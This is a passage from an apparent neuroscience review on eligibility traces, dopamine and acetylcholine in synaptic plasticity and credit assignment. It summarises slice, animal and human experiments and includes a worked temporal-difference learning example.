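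Uncontrolled dopamine may explain why earlier experiments in the striatum disagreed about whether a presynaptic spike before a postsynaptic one strengthens or weakens the synapse. Shindou and colleagues repeated the electrical stimulation from two earlier studies and measured the dopamine it released. Stimulation from one study raised dopamine by about 138 nanomolar and from the other by about 12, while Shindou and colleagues' own stimulation released no detectable dopamine. Some of the earlier pairings therefore probably included dopamine as a third factor without the experimenters' knowledge.

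### Two traces in the cortex

Kaiwen He and colleagues found in 2015 that synapses in the cortex keep separate traces for potentiation and depression. They recorded from neurons in the upper layers of slices of visual and prefrontal cortex while stimulating the neurons' inputs from the layer below. Gerstner and colleagues describe the experiment in detail.

When the presynaptic spike came first, the pairing left a trace that noradrenaline could turn into potentiation up to five seconds later, but not at ten. When the postsynaptic spikes came first, the pairing left a trace that serotonin could turn into depression up to 2.5 seconds later, but not at five. Drugs that imitate dopamine or acetylcholine had no effect in the visual cortex, though dopamine did promote potentiation in the frontal cortex.

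He and colleagues used both artificial and more natural versions of the experiment. In one artificial version, they repeated the pairing 200 times over 20 seconds and then applied the neuromodulator from a pipette for ten seconds. In a more natural version, they used a single presynaptic pulse and four postsynaptic spikes, then made the brain's own fibres release the neuromodulator for one second, repeating this sequence 40 times at 20-second intervals. The results of the two approaches agreed, and the neuromodulators had no effect when they came just before the pairing. This makes the cortical result one of the best-supported cases of a trace.

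If synapses keep separate traces, one chemical can strengthen them and another can weaken them, so the broadcast signal does not need negative values. In a model by He and colleagues, the two traces stabilised and prolonged the network's activity so that the network could predict when an event would occur.

### The hippocampus: dopamine a minute later

In *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*, Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen (2015) studied slices of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory of places and events. Synapses strengthened when the presynaptic spike came 10 milliseconds before the postsynaptic one and weakened when it came 20 milliseconds after. In each experiment, the researchers repeated the pairing 100 times over about eight minutes.

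If dopamine then flowed over the slice for about ten minutes, the pairing that normally weakened the synapse strengthened it instead. The synapse still strengthened when the dopamine started a minute after the pairing, but not after a much longer delay, which Gerstner and colleagues give as 10 minutes in their text and 30 minutes in a figure. In 2017, Brzosko's group found that acetylcholine during the pairing weakened the synapse even when the order of firing would normally strengthen it, and that dopamine within a minute again reversed the result.

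A minute is much longer than any delay in the striatum or cortex, but this may not be the same kind of trace. Dopamine had the effect only if weak stimulation of the synapse continued while dopamine was present. Shindou and colleagues argue that this conflicts with the idea of an eligibility trace, which should need no further activity. Gerstner and colleagues suggest that the process may be closer to stabilising memories than to learning from reward. When Brzosko's group simulated an animal learning the location of a reward, they gave their model a trace with a time constant of only two seconds.

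### Behavioural timescale plasticity

A different form of plasticity in the same part of the hippocampus works over seconds and needs very few repetitions. *Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity* (2025), a review, describes how plateau potentials trigger it. These are large, long-lasting rises in voltage in a neuron's branches, accompanied by a burst of spikes.

Katie Bittner and colleagues studied this process in living mice and in brain slices in 2017. Many neurons in the hippocampus are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular place. In the mice, artificially triggering a single plateau could make a neuron respond to a new place. In the slices, they sent ten pulses along a neuron's input fibres, which raised its voltage by about 10 millivolts without making it fire. They then injected current for 0.3 seconds to produce a plateau.

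The active synapses became stronger even when the input had stopped one or two seconds before the plateau. Five pairings produced about 200% potentiation, while Shindou and colleagues obtained 27% from 60 pairings.

Strengthening also occurred when the plateau came before the input. A trace at the synapse cannot explain this alone, because no trace existed yet when the plateau began. Gerstner and colleagues propose that the plateau's effect also lingers, with a time constant of about a second, so it can overlap with the trace whichever comes first.

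In the model of Bittner and colleagues, a presynaptic spike is enough to set the trace. Gerstner and colleagues think the postsynaptic side must also contribute, through a raised voltage at the synapse. They predict that input to a single synapse, or input that raises the voltage by less than 2 millivolts, should leave no trace even if a plateau follows.

In a later experiment, Jain and colleagues (*Dendritic Delayed and Stochastic CaMKII Activation*, 2023) induced behavioural timescale plasticity by releasing glutamate at individual spines, and the neighbouring spines hardly changed. This counts against the idea that many synapses must be active together, although one active spine could still raise its own voltage enough to meet the second condition.

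The plateau also differs from dopamine in reaching only one neuron's synapses. Gerstner and colleagues see two ways to fit it into a three-factor rule. A broadcast signal of surprise or novelty might make all the neurons ready to produce a plateau, though only some would produce one. Or each neuron might receive its own error signal, which would make the process more like training with correct answers than learning from reward.

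This plasticity makes place cells predictive. A mouse may cover 50 centimetres in the few seconds before a plateau, passing through places that other neurons represent. Strengthening the synapses from those neurons makes the place cell start firing before the animal reaches the spot where the plateau occurred. At a fork in a maze, for example, information about the coming choice could be available several seconds early.

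### A trace tuned to 120 milliseconds

In the cerebellum, which helps to correct movements, the delay that works best can be much shorter and more precise. The main neurons of the flocculus, a part of the cerebellum that adjusts eye movements, receive ordinary input through parallel fibres and an error signal through a climbing fibre. Aparna Suvrathan, Hannah Payne and Jennifer Raymond reported in 2016 that the parallel-fibre synapses changed when the error signal came about 120 milliseconds after the ordinary input, which is roughly how long visual errors take to reach the flocculus. In another part of the cerebellum, they found that different cells were tuned to different intervals.

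The table brings the experiments together, with all delays counted from the end of the activity.

| Study | Tissue | Activity | Later signal | Effect of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassenaer and Laurent, 2012 | Locust brain | Paired spikes | Octopamine | Depression when given after the pairing |
| Yagishita and colleagues, 2014 | Mouse nucleus accumbens slices | Glutamate at one spine plus postsynaptic spikes, for 1 second | Dopamine | Potentiation at −0.4, 0 and 1 second; none at −2 or 4 seconds |
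| He and colleagues, 2015 | Cortex slices | Presynaptic spike first | Noradrenaline | Potentiation up to 5 seconds; none at 10 seconds |
| He and colleagues, 2015 | Cortex slices | Postsynaptic spikes first | Serotonin | Depression up to 2.5 seconds; none at 5 seconds |
| Brzosko and colleagues, 2015 and 2017 | Hippocampus slices | 100 pairings over 8 minutes | Dopamine, with continued weak stimulation | Depression became potentiation up to 1 minute |
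| Suvrathan and colleagues, 2016 | Flocculus of the cerebellum | Parallel-fibre input | Climbing-fibre input | Strongest at about 0.12 seconds |
| Bittner and colleagues, 2017 | Mouse hippocampus | Input without spikes | Plateau potential | Potentiation at 1 to 2 seconds, and when the plateau came first |
| Shindou and colleagues, 2018 | Mouse dorsomedial striatum slices | One input plus three spikes | Dopamine | Potentiation at 2 seconds; none at −2, 0 or 4 seconds |

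Apart from the minute-long effect in the hippocampus, these delays are in or near the range that theorists had predicted. They also vary between brain areas. Gerstner and colleagues speculate that areas dealing with slower, more abstract events may have longer traces.

### Steady decay or a delayed peak?

In most models, a trace is largest when the activity occurs and then decays exponentially. *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces* (2025) calls this the traditional solution to delays, citing a 2025 review by Harel Shouval and Alfredo Kirkwood, who both worked on the cortical experiment.

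The measurements do not determine the shape of the decay. In the cortex, noradrenaline worked after a delay of five seconds but not ten. If the trace decays exponentially with a time constant of three seconds, 19% remains at five seconds and 4% at ten. With a time constant of five seconds, 37% and 14% remain. Either time constant would fit the results, depending on how small a trace the experiment could detect.

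Exponential decay fits the cerebellum and Shindou's striatal result less well, because it implies that the later signal should work best with no delay. A synapse whose trace peaks after a delay could give more credit to an action two seconds before a reward than to one that coincides with the reward. Researchers have begun to build models of such traces. Shindou and colleagues tested no delays between zero and two seconds, so the striatal peak could be anywhere in that gap or a little after it.

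They consider their result consistent with experiments that used electrical brain stimulation as the reward. In one of these, by Black and colleagues in 1985, a one-second delay severely impaired learning. That supports a short trace but does not suggest that learning improves when the signal is late. The action and the dopamine signal both take time in a living animal, which could explain part of the difference.

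Sosis and Rubin included two traces in their model, one for each order of presynaptic and postsynaptic spikes, partly because of the cortical evidence. But they gave both traces the same time constant, whereas in the cortex the trace for potentiation lasted about twice as long as the one for depression. In most of their tasks, replacing the two traces with one made little difference.

### From slices to living brains

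A brain slice has little of the ongoing activity that makes the distal reward problem hard. The cleanest experiments keep the synapse silent between the pairing and the neuromodulator, so they show that a trace can last through a quiet delay. They don't test whether it survives while both neurons keep firing, as it would have to in Izhikevich's model.

Shindou and colleagues describe an experiment by Simon Fisher and colleagues (2017) that came closer to natural conditions. In anaesthetised rats, Fisher's group paired activity at synapses from the cortex to the striatum, then presented a sensory stimulus and stimulated the area that contains dopamine neurons. The delayed signal altered the effect of the spike timing, as an eligibility trace would predict. But other input kept reaching the striatal neurons throughout the delay. Shindou and colleagues consider this a weakness, because that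 input, rather than a silent trace, could have carried the effect across the delay. However, a trace in an awake animal would also have to last through such input, so the two kinds of experiment complement each other.

The place-cell experiments provide some of the most direct evidence from living animals, since an artificial plateau changes what a neuron responds to while the animal moves, but they do not involve a delayed reward. Researchers have stimulated dopamine neurons in behaving mice at chosen times, which tests how delay affects actions but does not measure individual synapses. An animal that learns across a delay may not be using a synaptic trace, since Gerstner and colleagues point out that continuing activity in a network of neurons could also preserve the information.

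### What is the striatal trace made of?

The best-developed proposal comes from a group that includes some of the researchers behind the first striatal experiment. Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity*, simulated the chemistry inside a spine of a neuron with D1 receptors. In the model, the trace is an enzyme that calcium has primed but that needs dopamine to become active:

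1. When the presynaptic and postsynaptic neurons fire together, calcium enters the spine and binds to a protein called calmodulin.
2. Calcium and calmodulin bind to the enzyme adenylate cyclase 1 (AC1) and, after a short lag, prime it.
3. Dopamine activates D1 receptors, which release another protein that binds to AC1. The enzyme becomes active only when it has both signals.
4. Active AC1 produces cyclic AMP, a small messenger molecule, which activates protein kinase A (PKA).
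5. PKA acts on a protein called DARPP-32, which then blocks an enzyme that would otherwise keep CaMKII inactive.
6. CaMKII, a protein involved in many forms of plasticity, becomes active, and the spine grows.

The later steps last progressively longer, so a match between two signals within a second or two can produce a lasting change.

A simplified version of the model gives the readiness of AC1, here called A, at t seconds after the start of a one-second pairing:

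A = 0 for the first 0.3 seconds

A = 1 − e^(−(t − 0.3)/2) from 0.3 to 1.3 seconds

A = 0.39 × e^(−(t − 1.3)/2) after that

The change in the synapse is proportional to the sum of A over the 0.3 seconds of dopamine. Dopamine that starts with the pairing has no effect, because AC1 is not yet ready. The effect is largest for dopamine that starts at about 1.2 seconds, and falls to 69% of its maximum at 2 seconds and 15% at 5 seconds. This only approximately matches the experiment, in which Yagishita and colleagues saw the most growth when dopamine started at 0.6 seconds. These equations give 53% of the maximum at that time.

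There is good evidence that AC1 is involved, because a drug that inhibits it blocked the PKA response in spines. Two earlier models relied on a related enzyme, AC5, and predicted windows of 100 milliseconds and 20 seconds instead of about two seconds.

The model shows how the chemistry could produce such a window, but its timing is weaker evidence because it does not independently predict the window's length. The only measurements of AC1's lags, from an artificial preparation of insect cell membranes, gave a delay of about 2.5 seconds and a time constant of 13 seconds. Urakubo and colleagues considered these too long and chose 0.3 and 2 seconds to reproduce the window.

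The window also has to close quickly, which it can do because the spine is small. Phosphodiesterases, the enzymes that break down cyclic AMP, are in the cell membrane. A spine has about 100 times as much membrane for its volume as the cell body, so cyclic AMP disappears much faster in the spine. Yagishita and colleagues found that this rapid breakdown confined PKA activity to the effective window. In the simulations, compartments with a radius of more than one micrometre had windows longer than two seconds.

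Striatal neurons with the other main type of dopamine receptor, D2, may use the same enzyme, AC1, to detect a fall in dopamine. In Urakubo's model of these cells, the normal level of dopamine inhibits AC1. A 0.4-second dip in dopamine after the pairing removes this inhibition, which leads to PKA activation. A worse-than-expected outcome lowers dopamine, so it could strengthen different synapses from those that a reward strengthens.

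Researchers disagree about whether primed AC1 is the trace. Gerstner and colleagues suggest CaMKII, because its activity was confined to the stimulated spine and had roughly the same time course as the effective window. But in Urakubo's model, the important rise in CaMKII comes after dopamine arrives, which is too late to maintain the trace until then.

Shindou and colleagues point to calcium-permeable AMPA receptors, a type of glutamate receptor. A drug that blocks these receptors prevented dopamine-dependent potentiation, and electrical measurements suggested that more of them were present two and four seconds after a pairing. But dopamine no longer produced potentiation at four seconds, so the receptors alone cannot explain the timing.

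Other brain areas may use different molecules. In the cortex, noradrenaline acts through cyclic AMP, so Urakubo and colleagues suggest that AC1 could detect the coincidence there too, but the serotonin receptor responsible for synaptic depression does not use cyclic AMP. In the hippocampus, Jain and colleagues found that CaMKII activity during behavioural timescale plasticity was not specific to the stimulated synapse and extended over tens of seconds. They interpret this activity as an instructive signal, which would make it a candidate for the third factor rather than the local trace.

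### Tags that last an hour

Another kind of mark lasts much longer and helps preserve changes that have already occurred. In 1997, Uwe Frey and Richard Morris proposed synaptic tagging and capture to explain why some synaptic changes fade within hours while others persist. Strong activity at a synapse leaves a tag that lasts about an hour. If a signal such as dopamine causes the neuron to make new proteins during that time, the tagged synapse can capture them and its change becomes stable.

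This broadly fits a three-factor rule. But the synapse is already stronger a few minutes after the activity, and its strength falls back as the tag decays unless the proteins arrive. A silent eligibility trace doesn't change the synapse's strength before the third factor arrives. Experiments on fear learning in animals suggest a time span similar to that in slices, so an important event within the hour can help preserve a memory that would otherwise fade.

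An hour-long tag would do little to identify the action that earned a reward, because hundreds of other actions could leave tags in that hour.

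## When a late reward arrives, which actions get the credit?

If synapses keep eligibility traces, a reward should at first strengthen several recent actions, including some that did not help earn it. Repetition should then weed out the irrelevant ones. A learner without traces would credit only its latest action. Mice show the pattern expected with traces, and people can credit an earlier decision after a single reward. In rats, however, some credit also reaches places that no trace could have marked.

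### Rewarding a mouse for a spontaneous movement

In most reward experiments, an animal has to go to a particular place and operate a lever or another device, which limits what else it can do. Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, let mice wander around an open box and rewarded one of their ordinary movements. A wireless sensor recorded each mouse's motion, and a clustering algorithm sorted the recordings into about 35 types of movement, or actions. The algorithm also measured how similar any two actions were.

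In 15 of the mice, dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain, contained a light-sensitive protein. Whenever one of these mice performed its target action, a computer sent pulses of light into its brain for 0.6 seconds, which made these neurons fire. This released dopamine in the striatum in much the same way as an unexpected drop of sucrose does. Ten control mice had the same equipment but not the protein.

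The target action became significantly more frequent after only 10 to 15 stimulations. Similar actions also became more frequent, although they never triggered the light, and very different actions became rarer. With more stimulations, the mice narrowed their behaviour towards the target, which became their most common action. Most of the moderately similar actions either stayed somewhat more frequent than before or rose and then fell again. The control mice showed none of these changes.

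Tang and colleagues suggest that this result arose because similar actions use overlapping groups of neurons in the striatum. Dopamine that strengthens the synapses behind one action would then partly strengthen those behind similar actions, which is a mistake in structural credit assignment. The computer could also have produced the result by misclassifying similar actions and rewarding them, but the team found only about one such mistake in 98,000 stimulations.

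When a very different action began to trigger the light, the mice performed it more often, and the first action returned to its original frequency. Random stimulation at the same average rate did not maintain the new action, so the mice were responding to the link between action and dopamine rather than to the amount of dopamine.

### How far back the credit reached

An action's similarity to the target only partly explained whether it became more frequent. Tang and colleagues also measured how long before the target each action typically occurred in the period before training. Similarity and closeness in time together predicted how an action's frequency later changed better than either did alone.

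They then looked at transitions from one action to the next, using 1.2-second windows. Early in training, transitions typical of the last 1.2 seconds before the stimulation, or of the stimulation itself, became more frequent, but those typical of the time just afterwards did not.

This asymmetry helps to rule out the simpler explanation that movements before the rewarded one increase only because they usually lead to it. If a mouse usually rears before it turns left, more left turns might mean more rearing, but the movements that usually follow a left turn should then increase too. The asymmetry also fits the slice experiments, in which dopamine worked after the activity at a synapse but not before it.

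The dopamine in this experiment came immediately after the target action, so the mice did not have to link it to a much earlier action. The evidence for a trace is that actions that had not triggered the dopamine were also reinforced. A second experiment added a delay between the target action and the dopamine.

### When two actions earn the reward

Tang and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in untrained mice only when a mouse performed one chosen action and later a second. Any amount of time could pass between the two, and the mouse could do other things in the meantime. The chosen actions naturally occurred close together in time in some mice and far apart in others.

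Fourteen of the 15 mice learned the sequence, but those whose two actions were initially far apart in time generally needed more sessions. Neither the number of rewards, the similarity of the two actions, nor how often the mice had performed the sequence before training explained the difference. In the slower half of the group, the sequence tended to become suddenly more frequent in sessions when the typical gap between the two actions fell below two to four seconds.

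A trace like the one in Izhikevich's model would behave roughly this way. Only 2% of the first action's trace would remain after four seconds, and almost nothing after ten. The slow learners overcame this by learning the second action first, while still making many movements similar to the first action. They learned the first action only later.

Learning the second action can by itself make the first one learnable, because dopamine then follows the first action sooner. Suppose a mouse performs the second action at random, once every 30 seconds on average. After the first action, it will wait an average of 30 seconds for dopamine. If it learns to perform the second action ten times as often, the average wait will drop to three seconds, and the first action will still have a usable trace when the dopamine arrives. In the slow learners, the gap between the two actions did shrink before the first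 action became more precise.

An animal with a short trace can therefore learn a longer sequence in stages, if it sometimes performs the whole sequence by chance. Tang and colleagues caution that a mouse in a bare box has a limited range of behaviour, and that the exact window may depend on how long the dopamine lasts and where it acts.

### One reward, two decisions

After many rewards, a learner with eligibility traces and one without can behave alike, because one-step temporal-difference (TD) learning also eventually carries value back to early decisions. They differ most clearly after the first reward. In *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making*, Lehmann, Xu and colleagues (2019) designed a task for human participants around this difference.

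Participants moved through six states, each marked by a picture and offering a choice of two buttons. They were looking for a goal, and reaching it ended the episode. In the first episode, the computer took them to the goal in three steps, whichever buttons they pressed. It then fixed those choices as the correct ones for later episodes. For example, a participant who had pressed left two steps from the goal had to press left there again to stay on the path.

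The second episode began in a new state, and the first button press led to one of the states the participant had already seen. At the state one step from the goal, a one-step learner and a learner with traces should both repeat the rewarded choice. At the state two steps away, the one-step learner should choose at random, because only its final choice gained value in the first episode. The learner with traces should repeat its earlier choice there too.

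Participants repeated the choice two steps from the goal 85% of the time. The effect also appeared when sounds or positions on the screen replaced the pictures, so it did not depend on participants making up a story about the pictures.

People might simply repeat their last choice, whether or not it earned anything. To test this, Lehmann and colleagues returned ten participants to the same kind of state before they had received any reward. The participants repeated their choice 56% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. The test included only 32 choices, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 73%, but even 73% is below 85%.

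Pupil size was a second measure, because pupils widen in response to surprise and to errors in predicting reward, among other things. About a second after the state two steps from the goal appeared, participants' pupils were wider in the second episode than in the first. This difference disappeared when other people watched recordings of the same sequences and pressed buttons that had no effect, so familiarity with the state does not explain it. Pupil size followed the TD error more closely than it followed value, though the experiment was not designed to separate the two.

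Lehmann and colleagues also fitted learning algorithms to the choices from all seven episodes in each set of states. The best-fitting values of the trace-decay parameter λ were 0.69 for positions, 0.81 for pictures and 0.96 for sounds. The trace had a time constant of about ten seconds.

The choice two steps from the goal came roughly six to nine seconds before the reward. With a time constant of ten seconds, 40% to 55% of its trace would remain when the reward arrived. With a time constant of one second, less than 0.3% would remain, far too little to explain such a strong effect after one reward.

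### Why a behavioural trace need not be a synaptic one

Ten seconds is longer than traces last in slices of striatum or cortex, which suggests that something other than a chemical mark at a synapse helped people connect the reward with the earlier choice. The brain could have kept a record of that choice in several ways, and people's choices show only that some record lasted until the reward.

Neurons could bridge the delay by continuing to fire. Her, Huh and colleagues (2016), in *Neuronal activity in dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum*, recorded from rats that had to remember a choice until its outcome was revealed. Activity that reflected the choice appeared first in the dorsomedial striatum and then in the dorsolateral striatum. When the outcome came, neurons there carried information about both the choice and the reward. If a synapse is active again when the reward arrives, its eligibility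 trace does not have to last the whole delay.

The brain could also replay the sequence after the reward arrives. Replay may compress several seconds of experience into a fraction of a second, so even a very short trace could link the early steps to the reward. Lehmann and colleagues count both replay algorithms and methods that store the last few steps as learning "with eligibility trace", because their experiment cannot tell these apart.

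Another reason for doubt is that Tartaglia, Clarke and Herzog (2017), in *What to Choose Next*, found that the human trace decays with the number of decisions a person makes rather than with time. A chemical mark that decays at its own rate would fade with time, however many decisions the person made. Lehmann and colleagues did not vary the pace of their task, so they could not test this, and their ten-second time constant may reflect decay over two or three decisions. If so, a slower task would give a longer time constant in the same people.

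### Credit for a path not taken

A person or animal could also use model-based learning, which means working out what a reward implies from knowledge of how places or events are connected. In a task with only one known route, this can look just like learning from a long trace. A maze with several routes to the same reward can distinguish the two, since a trace can mark only places the animal has visited.

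In *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment*, Krausz, Comrie and colleagues (2023) built a triangular maze with 49 hexagonal spaces and a source of sugar water at each corner. Each corner delivered sugar water with its own probability, such as 90%, 50% or 10%. After every 50 to 70 runs, the experimenters changed the probabilities or moved a barrier, which closed some paths and opened others. Ten rats learned to favour corners that were closer and more likely to provide sugar water.

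During more than 16,000 runs, Krausz and colleagues measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. In nine of the ten rats, it rose clearly as the rat approached a corner, and it rose more if that corner had paid out on the last visit. Krausz and colleagues therefore used the dopamine level at each place as an estimate of that place's value. (Some researchers think such ramps are prediction errors instead.)

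After a reward, part of the increase in the estimate began near the corner and moved further back along the path each time the rat ran it, as value does in one-step TD learning. Older rewards therefore had their largest effect on dopamine further from the corner. But the most recent reward also raised dopamine along the entire path at once, as one would expect from long traces.

No single value of λ produces both effects. When Krausz and colleagues fitted TD(λ) to the dopamine data, the fitted λ was high, and the model did not reproduce the gradual movement.

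To find out what caused the path-wide change, they looked at runs in which a rat approached a corner by a different route from the one it had used on its last visit. They included only the parts that the two routes did not share. Dopamine was still higher on these parts if the last visit had earned a reward, and the rats were more likely to choose that corner again. These results held after the analysis accounted for the previous five outcomes, although the evidence was weaker when the rats took a different route than when they repeated the same one.

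| Mechanism | Changes the whole path after one reward | Moves value back over several runs | Changes a path the rat did not take |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | No | Yes | No |
| TD with long traces | Yes | No | No |
| Inference from a map | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dopamine in the rats | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model that combined one-step TD with inference from a map fitted the dopamine data better than either part alone. It also best explained the rats' left and right turns. This model has no long eligibility trace, so inference can produce a result that researchers using a simpler maze might have attributed to traces.

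The rats may still have had traces. The gradual movement covered two or three hexagons at a time, and a trace lasting about a second could have linked neighbouring places. But the rat result weakens the human evidence for a long trace, because participants could have inferred the value of their earlier choice from what they had learned about the order of the states. Lehmann and colleagues tested two model-based algorithms. Over all seven episodes, both fitted worse than the algorithms with traces, but either could in principle have produced the correct choice after one reward.

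Krausz and colleagues could not tell when the inference took place. It might happen at the corner, where rats often replay the path they have just run, or later, while the rat is running towards its next goal.

### Acetylcholine as a possible gate

Dopamine also rises around movements, although all these explanations assume that a burst of it carries information about reward. A synapse receives the same chemical in both cases. Suppose a rat presses a lever and turns towards the food tray one second later, and the turn releases some dopamine. With a time constant of one second, 37% of the eligibility trace from the press remains, so the dopamine will strengthen pressing whether or not any food arrives.

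Acetylcholine, another neuromodulator, might prevent this. In experiments by Jang and colleagues (2026), dopamine predicted later learning only when it followed a dip in acetylcholine. Christine Constantinople of New York University, who led the research, describes it in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Two signals, one decision* (2026). The rats showed how much they valued a reward by how long they would wait for it. Some cues gave information about the reward, while other events made the rats turn to one side.

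At the reward cues, dopamine carried a reward prediction error and acetylcholine dipped. At the turns, dopamine rose before the movement and predicted its vigor, and acetylcholine rose instead of dipping. The acetylcholine comes from neurons within the striatum, so it could determine how nearby synapses respond to the dopamine.

The dip alone was not enough for learning. Two reward cues each produced a prediction error and a dip, but the rats seemed to learn from the dopamine at only one of them. According to Constantinople, the relative timing of the dip differed between the cues by only tens of milliseconds, and this explained the difference in learning.

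In a three-factor rule, such a gate would multiply the existing terms by a fourth:

dw/dt = G × M × e

Here e is the eligibility trace, M is the dopamine signal, and G is 1 when acetylcholine permits learning and 0 when it does not. If G is 0 during the turn, the dopamine released by the movement does not strengthen pressing, and the trace for pressing continues to decay until the food comes. The gate would also reduce drift, because dopamine released by movement would no longer add to the average signal that reaches the traces.

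A gate of this kind controls when learning happens, but not which traces dopamine acts on. If the rat scratched after pressing the lever, both actions have traces when the food arrives, and an open gate lets dopamine act on both. EBRAINS's *New study shows how acetylcholine helps the brain to learn effectively* describes a model of the striatum with a more selective gate. In the model, acetylcholine opens brief windows in which only the neurons responsible for the action just completed can learn from the result. But when the reward is late, that action may be the scratch, so the brain would still need a record of earlier actions.

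The idea that acetylcholine determines when to learn came from earlier recordings in monkeys, where certain neurons in the striatum paused as dopamine neurons fired in response to reward. Researchers assumed that the pausing neurons released acetylcholine but had not identified them directly. Duhne, Mohebi and colleagues (2024), in *A mismatch between striatal cholinergic pauses and dopaminergic reward prediction errors*, made 100 acetylcholine-releasing neurons in rats sensitive to light to be sure which cells they were recording.

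Duhne and colleagues found no match between the pauses and the prediction errors. In the upper (dorsal) striatum, the neurons paused mainly after a sound that told the rat to move. In the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, 16 of 23 neurons fired more when a reward was announced, just as dopamine rose. The researchers measured dopamine in different rats, so they could not compare the two signals on the same trial. Even so, their results are hard to reconcile with a single gate that works the same way throughout the striatum.

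Differences between regions may explain part of the conflict. Bouabid, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured both chemicals across the striatum of mice in *An anatomical hotspot for striatal dopamine-acetylcholine interactions during reward and movement*. Opposite changes in the two were concentrated in one part of the dorsolateral striatum, where the dopamine peak came before the acetylcholine dip. In Jang's rats, the reverse order went with learning.

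The dip may also control how fast an animal learns, while dopamine determines what it learns. *Accumbal acetylcholine signals associative salience during learning* reports dips in the rat nucleus accumbens that fit this account. If it is right, G would vary continuously instead of switching between 0 and 1. In the dorsomedial striatum, *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency* found that the dip and the rise after it mainly reflected whether an outcome depended on the animal's action. Neurons of the striatum's direct pathway, which have D1 dopamine receptors, drove this response. A gate that depends on the neurons involved in an action could be more selective than one that opens for all neurons.

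Increases in acetylcholine may also matter. Bouabid, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Distinct spatially organized striatum-wide acetylcholine dynamics for the learning and extinction* that acetylcholine in the front of the dorsal striatum rose when mice received less reward than they expected. Blocking its release there made mice slower to stop responding to a cue that no longer predicted reward.

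## Does dopamine carry a temporal-difference error?

In many recordings, dopamine neurons behave much as a temporal-difference (TD) error would. They fire when an unexpected reward arrives or when a cue first signals that a reward is coming, and they stop firing when an expected reward does not arrive. Researchers still disagree about whether dopamine acts as an error signal in learning, and its behaviour differs between parts of the striatum.

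Whether dopamine carries a temporal-difference error affects how long an eligibility trace has to last. If dopamine rises at the first reliable sign of food, the trace of a lever press has to last only until that sign, rather than until the food arrives. Suppose a pellet arrives 30 seconds after a press, but the feeder clicks after one second. With a time constant of two seconds, 61% of the trace remains at the click and about one three-millionth remains when the pellet arrives.

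Cesarano applies the same reasoning to teaching. The credit a response receives depends on how many steps separate it from the first stimulus that reliably signals reward, even if the reward comes much later. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* suggests that such cues help explain how animals learn over delays longer than the few seconds that synaptic traces last.

### Recordings from monkeys

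The main evidence for the hypothesis came from recordings of single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reports that these neurons fired in short bursts when a monkey touched a morsel of apple or received a little fruit juice. Between 55% and 80% of the neurons responded, and they responded similarly to different rewards. Unpleasant events, such as a puff of air to the hand, did not produce these bursts.

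In one task, a monkey earned juice by touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the dopamine neurons fired just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and received no juice, their firing dropped well below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. That moment came more than a second after the light, with no other stimulus in between, so something in the brain must have kept track of the time.

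A signal of reward alone would have risen at every delivery of juice. A prediction error accounts for all three observations and also explains an older finding called blocking. If a light already predicts food and an experimenter adds a sound, the animal learns little about the sound because the food is fully expected and the error is zero.

Schultz and colleagues gave their model a separate weight for each time step after the cue so that it would reproduce the dip in dopamine firing at the moment an expected reward fails to arrive. Izhikevich's network did not represent elapsed time in this way and produced no dip. TD learning can therefore work without a long eligibility trace only if the brain passes through a series of distinguishable states during the delay. Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus for that long.

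Their model predicts that when several cues come in a row, the burst will move to the earliest reliable one. In principle, a long enough chain of cues could therefore bridge a delay of any length. But *Timing and expectation of reward* points out that experiments have shown only second-order conditioning, in which one cue comes to predict another that predicts the reward. Longer chains may be of little use to an animal.

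Later experiments tested the hypothesis in more complex tasks. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes one in which monkeys went through several steps with different chances of reward. The discounted sum of future rewards was highest in the middle of the sequence, and the dopamine responses closely followed the TD error calculated from these sums. In the maze experiment by Krausz and colleagues, rats' dopamine rose briefly when they found a newly opened path. A TD error would also rise if the path shortened the route to the sugar water, although novelty alone can activate dopamine neurons too.

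### Three trials with a cue

A small example shows how the error moves. A light comes on at an unpredictable time, a delay follows, and then a monkey receives juice worth 1. The learner has one value for the light and one for the delay, both starting at 0. The discount factor is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. The value before the light stays at 0 because nothing predicts when the light will come.

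On the first trial, the juice is unexpected and produces an error of 1. One-step TD raises only the value of the delay, to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from the light (value 0) to the delay (value 0.5) produces an error of 0.5, which raises the value of the light to 0.25. The juice then produces an error of only 0.5. On the third trial, the light produces an error for the first time.

With λ at 1, the trace of the light is still at full strength when the first juice arrives, so the values of the light and the delay both rise to 0.5 on the first trial. They stay equal from then on, so the step from the light to the delay never produces an error.

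| Method | Trial | Error at the light | Error at the start of the delay | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD (λ = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Full traces (λ = 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

One-step TD moves the error backward through the delay, while full traces make it jump from the juice to the light. With intermediate values of λ, part of the error jumps and part moves back through the delay. With λ at 0.9, the error at the start of the delay on the second trial is 0.05, a tenth of its size under one-step TD. If the juice does not come on the fourth trial, the error when it was due is −0.875 under both methods in the table.

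Without discounting, the errors in each trial add up to the reward, which is 1 here. So as the response to an expected reward shrinks, the errors earlier in the trial must grow by the same amount in total.

### A jump or a gradual shift?

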